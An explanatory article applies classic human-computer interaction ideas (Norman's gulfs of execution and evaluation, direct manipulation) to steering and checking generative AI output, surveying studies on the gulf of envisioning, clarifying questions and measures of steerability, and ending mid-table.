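# How well people can steer and evaluate AI-generated outputs by editing and direct manipulation

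## Acting on a system and judging the result: the basic ideas

Generative AI systems produce text, images, code and other material in response to instructions. Users have to get the system to produce what they have in mind and then check whether it did. The interface, through which they give instructions and see results, affects both tasks. Specialists in human-computer interaction developed most of the vocabulary for these tasks in the 1980s, while studying text editors and spreadsheets. Researchers now apply it to language models.

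Suppose a tenant has written a one-page letter asking her landlord to repair a boiler, and she thinks the sentence that sets a deadline sounds rude. She pastes the letter into a chatbot and asks for a more polite version of that sentence. The chatbot returns the whole letter. The deadline sentence is gentler, but two paragraphs earlier "three written requests" has become "several requests", and the line about the enclosed photographs is gone. She didn't ask for these changes, and the letter still reads well with them. If the dispute ever reaches a court, the number of written requests may be the fact that matters. To find the changes, she has to compare the two letters line by line, which takes longer than rewriting the one sentence herself would have.

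### The two gulfs and the seven stages

*Cognitive Engineering* (Norman, 1986) starts from a mismatch between people's goals, which are psychological, and a machine's controls and states, which are physical. Someone running a bath cares about the temperature and the total flow, but two separate taps control the amounts of hot and cold water. Norman describes this mismatch as two gulfs. The gulf of execution is the distance between what a person intends and the actions the system lets them take. The gulf of evaluation is the distance between what the system shows and what the person needs to know to judge the result. A designer can narrow either gulf, as a mixer tap does for the bath, and the user has to cross whatever distance remains by planning, learning and guesswork.

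Norman divides the crossing into seven stages. For the tenant they run like this:

1. Establishing the goal. She wants the boiler repaired without a quarrel.
2. Forming the intention. She decides to soften the deadline sentence.
3. Specifying the actions. She settles on a wording for the request, including how to identify the sentence and whether to add "leave the rest alone".
4. Executing them. She types the request and sends it.
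5. Perceiving the state of the system. A page of text appears.
6. Interpreting it. She works out which passages are new and what they now mean.
7. Evaluating it. She asks whether the sentence is polite and still firm, and whether the rest of the letter still makes her case.

Stages two to four take her perhaps half a minute. Most of the work is in the sixth, because she needs to know how two letters differ and the screen shows her only one.

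Norman warns that real activity does not follow the stages in order. People skip some, repeat others, or start in the middle by reacting to something they see. The tenant may notice that the model's opening paragraph is better than hers and decide on the spot to keep it. So an unrequested change, one the model makes outside what the user asked for, is not always a mistake, but she has to see it before she can decide whether to keep it.

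Norman's own worked example is also a letter. A writer prints a draft on a 1980s word-processing system and dislikes how it looks. The first intention, to improve the appearance, doesn't specify what to do. It leads to a second, to replace indented paragraphs with block paragraphs, and then a third, to change every ".pp" code in the source file to ".sp". Because the file shows codes and not the finished page, the writer needs a fourth intention, to format the file, to see whether the first two have worked. Execution takes the writer a lot of work, but evaluation only requires looking at the printout, since the system won't have reworded any of the text. The tenant is in nearly the opposite position, with easy execution and difficult evaluation.

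### Semantic and articulatory distance

*Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, 1985) explains why some interfaces feel more direct than others. It treats every way of operating a device, even flipping a switch, as an expression in a language, with a meaning and a physical form. Semantic distance is the gap between what the user intends and what the available expressions mean. It depends on whether the user can express the intention at all, and how concisely. Articulatory distance is the gap between an expression's meaning and its physical form. Pushing a mouse left to move a cursor left involves almost none, because the action resembles its effect, while typing a command such as "UP 6" involves more.

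The same distances appear when the user reads the result. Hutchins and colleagues illustrate the semantic distance with a water tank. An operator wants to control how fast the level rises, but the gauge shows only the current level, so the operator has to watch it, remember earlier readings and subtract. A display of the rate itself would remove the arithmetic. Similarly, the tenant can work out every change in the chatbot's letter, but only by comparing it with the old one. A copy with deletions struck through and insertions in colour would show her the changes directly.

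Output can also differ only in form. A moving graph and a table of numbers may carry the same information, but the graph is more direct for someone following a trend. A note from the chatbot listing its changes would be like the table. Because the model also generated the note, the note may leave out some changes.

How direct an interface is depends on the task. Hutchins and colleagues compare a piano with a violin. The piano is more direct for sounding middle C because one key plays the note, but the violin is more direct for vibrato because the player touches the string. They also distinguish directness from the feeling of directness that comes with practice. An expert in the text editor vi told them that he thinks "delete that word", his fingers type "dw", and the word vanishes. He still has to translate the thought into a command, but practice has made the translation automatic.

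Another ingredient is what they call engagement. Some interfaces are a conversation about a world the user does not touch, while others present a model world in which the user acts on the objects themselves. In a conversation, the user can refer to earlier statements but cannot operate on them. In a model world, the output of one step serves as material for the next, and the user can, for example, edit a letter directly on the screen.

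### Direct manipulation

The standard way to build such a world dates from the early 1980s. In *Direct Manipulation* (1983), Shneiderman asked why a few programs had enthusiastic users while most met with grudging acceptance or hostility. He looked at full-screen text editors, the early spreadsheet VisiCalc, arcade games and computer-aided design. He supports some of this enthusiasm with a study by Roberts, in which work took half as long with full-screen editors as with line editors, which showed one line of the document at a time. His name for the style, direct manipulation, means acting on a visible object by quick, reversible physical actions whose effect shows at once. He broke it down into four principles. Three became standard, and the fourth was about learning a program in layers.

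The first is continuous representation of the object of interest. This helps with execution by giving the user something to point at and a reminder of what there is to work on. It also helps with evaluation by keeping the current state in view, so the tenant would see her softened sentence between the same sentences as before.

The second principle replaces complex syntax with physical actions or labelled buttons. Users don't have to recall a command language, and they can point at a sentence instead of describing it in words that could be misread. Less obviously, the principle also helps them evaluate the result. Users who have chosen exactly where to act know where to look for the effect, as long as the software changes only what they selected.

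Under the third, operations are rapid, incremental and reversible, and their effect on the object is visible immediately. This makes it easy to try things out. Small steps also produce small differences, which are easier to check than large ones. Speed matters because people forget what they did. Norman's refrigerator had two interacting temperature controls and needed 24 hours to settle after each adjustment, by which time he could hardly connect the result with what he had done. Undo would restore the tenant's letter completely, but she has no reason to use it until she notices the missing line.

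Direct manipulation does not suit every task. Hutchins and colleagues point out that a script handles repetitive work better, that pointing requires a precise hand, and that a concrete object on a screen is a poor way to represent a whole class of objects. Softening one sentence by hand is easy, but softening every deadline in forty letters is better done by describing the change in words. A direct interface also doesn't supply knowledge of the task, so seeing the sentence in place won't help a tenant who cannot tell a firm deadline from a weak one. Shneiderman cautions that pictures may not help either, citing experiments in which programmers with a detailed flowchart understood, debugged and modified code no better than those with the code alone.

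By the 1990s, direct manipulation had a rival in software that acts for the user. In *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents*, Shneiderman and Maes (1997) debated the two approaches before two conference audiences. Pattie Maes, of the MIT Media Laboratory, spoke for software agents, programs that learn a person's habits, take the initiative and keep running while the person does something else. She argued that the web was too big and changeable to lay out on a screen, that its new users had no training, and that overloaded people delegate. As an example, she said she would not repair her own car even if it had a perfect interface for the job. Shneiderman wanted users to be able to predict and control what a system does, because he believed that only then would they take responsibility for the outcome. His position paper for the same debate, *Direct Manipulation for Comprehensible, Predictable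 and Controllable User Interfaces*, warns that surprising changes by an adaptive system force users to stop and see what has happened, and leave them anxious about the next one. Still, Maes called agents a complement to direct manipulation, and Shneiderman accepted adaptive algorithms under the surface if behaviour on the surface stayed predictable. Much of their remaining disagreement came from the work each had in mind. Maes had concentrated on tasks in which errors do little harm, such as suggesting a web page that the user turns out not to want, while Shneiderman was also thinking of medical, financial and military systems.

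### What generative models change

When people ask a language model to edit a document, they delegate work on the sort of object they had become used to handling directly. In *Direct manipulation*, part of a retrospective on the Xerox Star office computer, Johnson and Roberts observed that direct manipulation encourages people to think of a system as a tool, while natural language encourages them to think of it as an assistant. The tenant's chatbot encourages her to think of it as an assistant, though she wanted the precision of a tool. Three assumptions behind the older theory also fail.

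One is that the same action has the same result. The vi user could learn to type "dw" without thinking because it deletes a word every time. Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning*, list probabilistic outputs among the new features of language models. The tenant could therefore send an identical request tomorrow and get a different letter. Small changes in wording can also have large effects. According to Masson, Malacria and colleagues (2024), in *DirectGPT*, trying to edit one part of a text often leads the model to change other parts that should have stayed the same. They were writing about models now more than two years old, and how often newer ones do this would need to be measured. But as long as results vary, a user who has checked one edit still knows little about the next.

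The range of functions is also open-ended. A word processor displays its finite set of commands in menus, and Norman valued such visible options because they help people form intentions. An empty prompt box has no such list, so users must form an intention and write a prompt before knowing what the model can do or what it will return. Subramonyam and colleagues call this difficulty the gulf of envisioning.

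AI-generated output can also be fluent but wrong. In the systems of the 1980s, the display showed the state of the machine. If a spreadsheet cell showed 340, the cell held 340, and the designer's concern was whether the user would read it correctly. The phrase "several requests" is easy to read, but whether it is right depends on the tenant's correspondence. If the model had drafted the letter from her emails, she would have to go back to them to find out. Fluent prose makes interpretation, the sixth stage, effortless, but it doesn't help with evaluation, the seventh.

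Subramonyam and colleagues argue from theory that language models narrow the gulf of execution and may widen the gulf of evaluation. The first claim is overstated. Ordinary English shortens the semantic distance, since the tenant can ask for "polite but still firm", which no menu offers. But the articulatory distance has, if anything, grown, because she has to describe in words a sentence that she could have pointed at.

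### Kinds of interface

Designers have tried several ways to make it easier to act on a system or to judge the result. The table shows the main ones as the tenant would encounter them.

| Interface | How she asks | What she sees afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | Types a request that describes the sentence | A second copy of the whole letter, further down the conversation |
| Editor beside a chat | Types the same request, with the letter open in its own pane | The new version of the letter in that pane |
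| Selection | Highlights the sentence and types "more polite" | The letter, with new words where she highlighted |
| Slider | Drags a control from "blunt" towards "courteous" | The text at the new setting |
| Marked changes | In any of the ways above | Deletions and insertions marked in the letter itself |
| Approval step | Hands over a larger task, such as writing the letter and sending it | A pause before the letter goes, and a request for her consent |

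Real products combine these ways of interacting. Plain chat departs furthest from Shneiderman's principles. The document has no fixed place on the screen as the conversation scrolls, and users have to describe the part they want to change instead of pointing to it. Masson and colleagues also note that a request to return to an earlier version is itself added to the history and can affect later results. Products that put an editor beside the chat give the document a fixed place.

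By selecting part of an output, a user can make a localised edit, a change confined to that part. How well the change is confined depends on whether the software passes the selection to the model as a hint or enforces the boundary itself, as Masson and colleagues' prototype DirectGPT does. A slider suits qualities that vary by degree, such as length or formality, but is of little use for an instruction like "mention the photographs".

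Marked changes help the user evaluate the output. A suggestion that the user can accept or dismiss directly in the document is an executable edit. Approval steps belong to delegated work. Shneiderman noted in 1997 that consulting users before a change is helpful, but the interruptions may break their train of thought and annoy them. The value of an approval step also depends on what it shows the user. If a box contains only the words "Send letter?", the tenant can't see that the line about the photographs is gone.

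## Forming and stating an intention before seeing any output

The tenant in the boiler dispute had a finished letter and knew which sentence she disliked. People who ask a model for a new text have no draft to react to, so they must decide what they want and put it into words before they see any output. Subramonyam and colleagues named this difficulty the gulf of envisioning and divided it into three gaps.

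The capability gap is not knowing what the model can do or how to turn a goal into a task it can carry out. Someone who wants two pages cut to one may not realise they need to say which points to keep. The instruction gap is the difficulty of wording a request to get the intended result. The intentionality gap is the lack of a clear idea of what the result should be, which also leaves the user with no standard for judging it.

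Chatbots differ from older software on three dimensions that help explain the gaps. Functional flexibility is the range of tasks a system can perform. A calculator has a key for each of its few tasks, while a chatbot can perform a great many and labels almost none of them. Intent specificity is how precisely users state what they want. A calculator needs a complete sum, but a chatbot accepts requests at any level of detail and shows no error message when one is vague. Output determinacy is how far the input fixes the output. A sum has one answer, but a request for a speech has many acceptable ones, and the user usually sees only one of them.

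### The toast for Taylor

Subramonyam and colleagues illustrate the problem with a user who types "Write a toast for Taylor" and may get something generic. Their fuller prompt says that Taylor is the speaker's best friend and is retiring, and that the toast is for the retirement party. It asks for a heartwarming toast of about five minutes that includes some humour and wishes Taylor well on the golf course. They don't assign each detail to a gap, but they treat the speaker's role, the tone and subject matter such as golf as matters of instruction. The gap a detail belongs to depends on why the user left it out.

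| Missing detail | Likely gap | Why the speaker left it out |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor is a best friend | Instruction | It is so familiar that the speaker forgot to mention it |
| The occasion is a retirement party | Instruction | Anyone helping in person would already know |
| Heartwarming, with some humour | Intentionality, then instruction | The speaker hasn't decided how funny to be, and "humorous" covers many kinds of joke |
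| Good wishes for the golf course | Intentionality, or instruction if golf was in mind all along | The speaker hasn't thought about what the toast should cover |
| About five minutes long | Capability | The speaker doesn't know whether the model can write to a speaking time or needs a word count |

A form with boxes for the occasion and the relationship would collect the first two details, but it would do little to help a speaker who can't decide whether to be funny.

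### The argument for a new gulf

Designers used to be able to take the user's intention as given. When someone clicks the Bold button, the designer doesn't need to know how that person came to want a bold word. Designers studied a task, worked out what people would want to do, and provided a control for each action.

The argument's next premise is that a prompt removes this arrangement. The user's only operation is to state what they want, so the paper says "intentions are the actions." This is a little too strong, because the user still has to choose words and type them, but they don't have to pick from a menu of likely intentions.

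The last premise is that people usually form detailed intentions by doing the work. Writers plan a little, write a little, review it and change the plan. Doing a task also reminds people of steps they forget when describing it, which is why it is hard to explain how to make a peanut butter sandwich without making one. When a model does the drafting, the user loses these reminders and has to imagine the work in advance. If all three premises hold, prompting creates a difficulty that users of older software mostly avoided.

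Many users sensibly skip the planning. Someone who needs only a passable toast can type five words and accept the result, and Subramonyam and colleagues concede that much everyday work is routine. But when quality matters, users who skipped the planning have to start by judging a finished text with little idea of what it should have contained. They may also fixate on the first version and polish it when a different approach would have been better.

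### Is it only the gulf of execution?

A sceptic could say that this problem is the gulf of execution under another name. Norman's seven stages of action already include forming an intention, and Hutchins and colleagues' concept of semantic distance covers whether users can express what they mean. Some researchers still treat the problem this way. *Bridging Gulfs in UI Generation through Semantic Guidance* (2026), a study of 14 practitioners who design or build software interfaces, describes helping users articulate a design intention as a way to reduce the gulf of execution.

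The definitions of these gulfs and gaps have also changed. In 2024, Subramonyam and colleagues wrote that language models narrow the gulf of execution. In *Envisioning*, Subramonyam and Seifert (2025) wrote that the gulf of envisioning replaces the gulf of execution, and they swapped the meanings of the capability and intentionality gaps.

If the speaker hired a ghostwriter who could write anything and understood every request exactly, the capability and instruction gaps would disappear, but the speaker might still not know whether to be funny. Those two gaps concern the fit between a person and a system, so the sceptic is largely right about them. Norman's two gulfs are distances from something the person already wants. Better controls or a clearer display can shorten them, but neither would settle whether to be funny. The intentionality gap is therefore a real addition to Norman's scheme.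 People who commission speeches or buildings have always faced it, but prompting has made it a routine part of using software.

Some evidence suggests that users experience the gaps separately. Two studies of image tools, *ToMigo* (2026) and *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Wen, Hegemann and colleagues, 2026), found no standard measure of how well output matches intentions, so each team wrote a questionnaire with a pair of statements for each gap. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, people who wrote their own prompts gave average ratings of 5.1 out of 7 for instruction, 4.5 for capability and 3.9 for intentionality, where higher means less difficulty. They seem to have found it easier to say what they wanted than to know it. However, the scores are only roughly comparable because the statements differ from gap to gap.

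### Learning the criteria from the output

People often discover what they want by seeing an attempt that falls short. Research on design and problem-solving describes the problem and its solution as developing together, because each attempt exposes a requirement nobody had thought of. Subramonyam and colleagues cite an early study of artists asked to draw a still life. Those who spent time rearranging the objects and changing their viewpoint produced drawings that experts judged more original.

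Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoverLLM*, give the example of a user who asks for a personal essay about a hard lesson. The first draft is too formal, the next too emotional, and a toned-down version too distant. Only then does the user realise that the essay should reveal something personal while staying emotionally restrained. Kim and colleagues express the process as a rule:

*I*ₜ₊₁ = *I*ₜ ∪ {*i* ∈ *R*(*I*ₜ) : φ(*r*ₜ, *i*) = 1}

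Here *I*ₜ is the set of requirements the user can state at turn *t*, and *R*(*I*ₜ) is the set of more specific requirements the user would recognise but hasn't yet formed. The function φ equals 1 when the model's response *r*ₜ asks directly about one of these unformed requirements or shows an example that meets it. For instance, someone who wants a poem about a pet but hasn't thought of a cat can't ask for a cat poem until a response mentions cats. A sample verse about a cat can add that requirement to *I*ₜ, while the open question "What type of pet?" adds nothing.

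Under this rule, requirements only accumulate, but real users also loosen or reinterpret them, as Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed in *Who Validates the Validators?*. They asked nine practitioners who had built products on language models to devise automatic tests for a model that picked out well-known names from 100 tweets and described each name in a sentence. The practitioners used EvalGen, a tool in which users list criteria and mark individual outputs good or bad. EvalGen then generates candidate tests for each criterion and selects those that best match the marks. Participants had up to 40 minutes and thought aloud as they worked.

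Five of the nine changed their criteria while grading, which the researchers call criteria drift. They wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and they reinterpreted existing ones. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," one participant said. One participant realized that a rule against hashtags could mean either leaving out the name in "#Nike" or keeping "Nike" without the symbol. Two others began by requiring every extracted name to be a proper noun, then decided after seeing the outputs that it was enough for most of them to be. One of these two also gave some outputs a bad grade only to stay consistent with earlier grades.

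The hashtag case is a clear gain because the participant found a decision that the original rule had left open. The proper-noun case is harder to interpret, because the two participants may have realised that their rule was too strict or may have lowered their standard to fit the model's output. Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully determine criteria before judging outputs, and they doubt that more time would settle them. A study of nine people in one short session can't establish such a general claim, but it does show that experienced practitioners revise their criteria in this way.

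People who take their standards from a model's output may adopt the model's tendencies, much as its suggestions can shift a writer's opinions. To guard against this, they can write down fixed requirements before reading the first draft and leave matters of taste until afterwards. For example, someone preparing a five-minute speech can note the time limit in advance and decide about jokes later.

### Clarifying questions

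A system can help users work out what they want by asking them questions, though this assumes they have answers to give. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025), a benchmark with simulated users, found that models can generally uncover unstated preferences through conversation, but their success varied considerably by task.

Kim and colleagues compared models on writing and drawing tasks, also with simulated users. When they instructed two small models to help users discover their intentions, Qwen3-8B offered concrete options, and the share of hidden requirements uncovered in creative writing rose from 35.2% to 39.0%. Llama-3.1-8B mainly asked questions that the simulated users couldn't answer, and its share in drawing fell from 45.6% to 40.0%. The experiment's design partly builds in this result, because the researchers programmed the users to be unable to state requirements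 they hadn't yet discovered. Real people probably have that limitation only some of the time, and the result applies only when they do.

Asking questions with pictures as answer options avoids the problem. When someone wants an icon for a hiking club, Wen and colleagues' system asks what the main element should be and shows pictures of mountains, backpacks, boots and trails. Each choice goes into a list of requirements that the user can edit before generating the final image. In a study with 128 participants, people who used the system rated the match between their intention and the image 19.8% higher than people who wrote their own prompts, and they reported no greater workload. Because users were rating images they had helped to specify, their ratings may partly reflect satisfaction with the process.

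Satisfaction can also make people less careful. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock and arranging its installation. Half answered two clarifying questions before seeing the assistant's recommendation, and half saw it straight away. Each participant saw one recommendation that met all the stated requirements and two that each broke one. In the smart-lock task, the lock had to be installed within a week. One clarifying question was whether participants would rather install it themselves or have someone else do it. The faulty recommendation respected that preference but specified a two-week delivery.

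| Measure | Without questions | With questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reading the recommendation | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because without questions the software chose between the possible preferences at random, which gave participants more reason to ask for changes. But participants who had answered questions also accepted more of the faulty recommendations, which broke a requirement shown on the screen beside the chat. The questions made people more willing to accept a recommendation but not noticeably better at telling a good one from a bad one. The difference between the acceptance rates for correct and faulty recommendations was 22 percentage points without questions and 24 with them.

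Participants were also more likely to miss an error in a part of the plan that a question had covered. They accepted 60% of the faulty recommendations when the error was in such a part, and 43% when it was elsewhere. Seeing their own preference respected may have persuaded them that the assistant had handled that part correctly. Zheng and colleagues prepared the requests in advance, along with recommendations generated by language models, so these effects may differ in size when people ask for things they actually need.

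### Generated controls and alternative drafts

Another remedy is to present the choices as buttons and checkboxes. In *Dynamic Prompt Middleware*, Drosos, Williams and colleagues (2025) tested controls that a model generates from the user's prompt. If someone asks for an explanation of a spreadsheet formula, the program might let them choose between basic and advanced detail, and between learning to apply the formula and learning to fix it. Each selection adds wording to the prompt. Sixteen people tried both these controls and a fixed set of general ones on tasks such as understanding a piece of code. GPT-4 Turbo produced the explanations.

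Participants rated the generated controls as more effective than the other set (6.4 versus 5.8 out of 7) and felt less need for further control, but didn't find them significantly more useful for understanding the material. The study didn't test plain chat, so it can't show that either set of controls works better than typing.

Many participants struggled to predict what an option would do. In one answer, for instance, changing the level of expertise also changed the number of examples. Some people learned what the options meant by clicking each in turn and watching the answer change. The design encourages this because the program selects the initial values and produces an answer before the user adjusts them. The controls often help people revise an intention after seeing output. A few participants, however, thought the fixed controls made it easier to define what they wanted beforehand,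 since the options were there before they typed a prompt.

Showing several drafts side by side would let users compare possibilities without having to name them. Subramonyam and colleagues recommend it based on a review of existing tools, and it might reduce fixation on the first version. The evidence from users is indirect. Kim and colleagues trained models to offer options while a user's intention was vague and to refine a single version once it became clear. In a study with 75 crowdworkers, the trained models led to higher satisfaction and shorter completion times. But the training changed several aspects of the conversation at once, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from seeing alternatives. The time needed to compare drafts also depends on the medium. A user can compare four icons at a glance, but four complete toasts take four times as long to read as one, so a few alternative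 opening lines would be a quicker way to settle the tone.

### Whether stronger models have narrowed the gulf

Stronger models have probably narrowed parts of the gulf. A more capable model can do more of what people ask, and if it handles loosely worded prompts better, users need less skill at prompting. But knowing what a model can do may become harder as the range of possible tasks grows.

A model can also fill in missing details with sensible guesses. Wen and colleagues tested this in simulation by having software rewrite prompts without asking the user anything. The rewriting brought little improvement overall, but on interior design it raised a score for similarity to the intended image from 0.36 to 0.62. Asking questions raised the score only a little further, to 0.67. Guesses can apparently help a lot when most people want similar things, but they are less help to a speaker whose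 toast depends on facts about Taylor that only the speaker knows.

The intentionality gap is the least likely to close with better models alone, because a model can't retrieve a preference that the user hasn't formed. Shankar and colleagues likewise argue that a better model wouldn't remove every mismatch they saw, since some came from criteria that participants had never put into words. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the gulf as open, and calls for both easier ways to guide models and models that understand their users better. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) reports that when an AI agent carries out a long task, the difficulty can return whenever the user has to step in. The size of any improvement from newer models is unknown, because none of these studies gave the same people the same tasks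 with older and newer models. That comparison would also require a measure of steerability.

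## Measuring how well people can steer a model

A generative model may give a disappointing result because it can't produce what the person wanted, or because it can but the person couldn't get it to. *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* (Vafa, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) separates these two causes with a short piece of algebra, then measures the second by asking people to reproduce pictures and headlines that a model has already generated.

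They measure what they call steerability, which is how close a user with a given goal can bring a model to the best output it can generate. Other researchers use the word differently. Miehling, Desmond and colleagues, for instance, use it in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* to mean how far a prompt can shift the persona a model adopts.

### The producibility gap and the steerability gap

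Suppose an illustrator wants a picture of a fox asleep in a red wheelbarrow, seen from above at dusk, and can score any picture out of 10 for how well it suits her book. The best conceivable picture scores 10. The best one the model can generate scores 9, because it never gets the straw quite right. After an afternoon of prompting, she has a picture that scores 4, because the fox is awake and the view is from the side. Of the six points she is missing, one is due to the model's limits, and she could have gained the other five with the right prompt.

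Vafa and colleagues express this for any user and any model. Let *X* be the set of all possible outputs and *S* the set that the model can generate. Let *r* be the user's scoring function, *h* the output the user ends up with, and best(·) the highest score in a set. Then:

best(*X*) − *r*(*h*) = [best(*X*) − best(*S*)] + [best(*S*) − *r*(*h*)]

The first bracket is the producibility gap. It depends on producibility, the range and quality of outputs the model can generate, and does not change with the user's skill at writing prompts. The second bracket is the steerability gap. It depends on the model, the user and the interface, so one model can have a large gap with a prompt box and a small one with better controls. To describe a model as a whole, Vafa and colleagues average both gaps over the goals people might have.

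The equation is true for any numbers, since best(*S*) cancels out. It is useful because it shows which part of the shortfall a change to the model has affected. Here is the illustrator's case again, with two other models:

| Model | Best conceivable | Best it can generate | What she reaches | Producibility gap | Steerability gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her present model | 10 | 9 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
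| One that also draws straw well | 10 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| One that always returns the same picture | 10 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 0 |

The second model is better but has a wider steerability gap, even though she is no worse off with it. The third is perfectly steerable but useless to her. Neither gap is enough by itself to choose a model, and Vafa and colleagues recommend measuring both. Many established benchmarks measure only the first gap. For example, Inception Score and Fréchet Inception Distance, two common metrics for image models, measure image quality without involving a user.

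Vafa and colleagues also demonstrated the trade-off on a real model. Image models start from random noise set by a number called the seed, so the same prompt gives different pictures with different seeds. The researchers restricted a version of Stable Diffusion to one, two or three seeds instead of the usual four billion or so. With fewer seeds, users came closer to their targets, but the model was worse at approximating pictures made by other models.

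### The reproduction test

The steerability gap is difficult to measure directly because researchers rarely know exactly what a user wants. Even if they did, they would have to search everything the model can generate to find the best match.

The reproduction test avoids both problems. The researchers sample an output from the model, show it to a person, and ask them to reproduce it as closely as they can with the same model. Other people then rate the match. The person's score for any output *x* is the negative of its distance from the target, so a perfect copy scores 0 and everything else scores less. No conceivable output can beat a perfect copy, so best(*X*) is 0. The model has already generated the target, so best(*S*) is also 0. The producibility gap is therefore zero, and any remaining distance is the steerability gap.

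In some earlier games, players tried to reproduce a target image using an image model. *ArtWhisperer* (2023) collected 51,026 attempts by 2,250 players, but some of its targets were natural images, which a model may be unable to produce. A player's failure to match one could therefore come from the model's limits or from the player's difficulty steering it.

### Results for image models

The main study covered ten text-to-image models, including OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 and four versions of Stable Diffusion. Each target was a picture that a model had generated from a random caption in a public dataset. A participant saw the target and had five attempts to reproduce it by writing prompts, and could see the latest result before each new attempt. The 277 participants worked on 554 targets and generated 2,770 pictures. These figures come from the preprint. Vafa and colleagues report the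 same overall finding, without the figures, in the abstract of the version published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference.

Raters imagined wanting the target picture and getting the copy instead. They would have been unsatisfied with 60% of the copies (very unsatisfied with 27%) and very satisfied with 10%. The raters saw pictures from every attempt, so the 60% covers all of the attempts, not just the fifth.

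Further attempts helped only modestly. Raters judged the fifth picture closer to the target than the first in 62% of cases, where chance would give 50%. The rate ranged from 51% for one version of Stable Diffusion to 74% for Luma Labs' Photon-flash. When players in *ArtWhisperer* revised a prompt, the picture improved only 40–60% of the time for most targets.

The researchers also used DreamSim, an automatic measure designed to mirror human judgements of visual similarity. For the eight models other than the two DALL-Es, the average similarity to the target did rise, from 0.639 on the first attempt to 0.695 on the fifth, but any one person could easily finish with a worse picture than their first.

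Poor descriptions were only part of the problem. Raters also saw each participant's prompt beside the target and the picture the prompt had produced, and chose which of the two it described better. If models followed prompts faithfully, raters should usually have chosen the generated picture, but they chose the target 54% of the time for first prompts and 62% for last prompts. By the fifth attempt, many participants had described the target reasonably well and the model had drawn something else. In Norman's terms, they had specified the right action and the system had not carried it out, so advice on writing clearer prompts would have given them limited help.

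Random variation accounts for some of the remaining distance. Participants didn't know the target's seed, so even the original caption would have given them a different picture. Letting them choose seeds made no significant difference, which is unsurprising when there are billions to choose from. The preprint doesn't report how close the original caption comes to the target when run with new seeds. That baseline would show how much of the gap better wording could close.

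### Blind rewriting

A participant's best picture may be better than their first because they learned how the model responds, or simply because they had five tries. To separate these explanations, Vafa and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, only the first prompt from each of 100 participant sessions. GPT-4o rewrote each prompt several times without any information about the target or the earlier pictures. The researchers made a picture from each rewrite and kept the one closest to the target. They then compared how much it improved on the participant's first picture with how much the participant had improved.

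Blind rewriting achieved 52% of the participants' improvement with the same number of rewrites as they had, and 87% with 20 rewrites. Vafa and colleagues treat the gain from blind rewriting as an estimate of how much people would gain by varying their prompts at random.

The estimate is probably somewhat too high because the researchers told GPT-4o to make its variations "more detailed". That is a sensible strategy for copying a picture, so the variations weren't purely random. The 20-rewrite figure also compares 20 attempts with the participants' four. Even so, about half of what looked like skill at revising prompts may have come from having several chances.

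Blind rewriting would not work as a tool by itself, because the researchers picked the closest picture by comparing each one with the target. In practice, someone who knows the goal has to choose. But the experiment suggests that software could produce the variations and the user could pick one.

### Results for language models

A smaller study tested five language models, including GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on news headlines. The researchers created targets by having each model rewrite real headlines in a particular style and tone. In the steering task, 62 people saw an original headline and its target, and had five attempts to get the model to turn the original into the target. They could not use any word that appeared only in the target, which prevented them from telling the model to repeat it.

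Another 70 people rated the results and were very satisfied with about 17% of the headlines, a better result than for the pictures. But they judged the last attempt closer to the target than the first only 47% of the time, which is no better than chance. The rate was 59% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 40% for GPT-4o, with a standard error of about six points each.

One participant's session shows how revision can go wrong. The original headline was about what the actor James Gandolfini's son had learned the night before. The target headline called the son the "progeny" of a *Sopranos* icon and promised a critical analysis of his artistic evolution. The participant first asked for the tone of a sceptical scientific article, and the model returned a headline that was already close to the target, with both "artistic evolution" and "a critical examination" in it. The participant then kept adding instructions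 to the same prompt, asking for a headline that was more artistic, then less scientific, then with fewer fancy words, and by the fifth attempt both phrases were gone.

The ban on words from the target also shows that the equation leaves out the user's effort. A language model can output almost any text if the user types the text and asks for it back. In the strict sense, the steerability gap for text can therefore always fall to zero, but only if the user does all the writing. A useful measure for text would have to record how much work the user did as well as how close they came to the target.

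### Steering by choosing among suggested images

Vafa and colleagues then tried an interface based on the division of labour that blind rewriting suggests. The user types only one prompt and gets a picture. In each of four rounds, the system offers two variations, and the user picks one or keeps the current picture. Like Wen and colleagues' picture questions, the method lets people recognise what they want without having to describe it.

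The system makes a variation by mixing the noise behind the current picture, *z*, with fresh noise, *ε*:

*z*′ = [(1 − *s*)*z* + *sε*] / √(*s*² + (1 − *s*)²)

The number *s* sets the size of the step. When *s* is close to 0, the new picture is nearly a copy, and when *s* is 1, it is an unrelated picture made from the same prompt. The denominator keeps the mixture as variable as ordinary noise, which the model needs to produce a normal picture.

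Steps that are too small make little progress in four rounds, while steps that are too large discard the progress already made. The researchers therefore used reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, to find a good step size for each round. Training on real people would have been expensive, so they simulated 60,000 sessions. In each session, a simulated user always chose the picture that DreamSim scored as closest to the target, and the reward was the improvement between the first picture and the last. The part of the system that chose the step sizes had no access to the target, just as it would have no access to a real user's goal. *The Steerability of Generative Models* (Bentley, 2025) calls this approach reinforcement learning for human steering.

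In a test with 500 people, some wrote prompts as before and others chose among suggestions made with either random steps or the trained ones. Everyone used Stable Diffusion 1.4, an older and smaller model whose noise the researchers could alter. Some targets came from the same kind of caption as in the main study, and others were geometric tile patterns, which are hard to describe. The gains below are the average rise in DreamSim score from the first picture to the last.

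| Method | Gain, ordinary captions | Last picture better than first | Gain, tile patterns | Last picture better than first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
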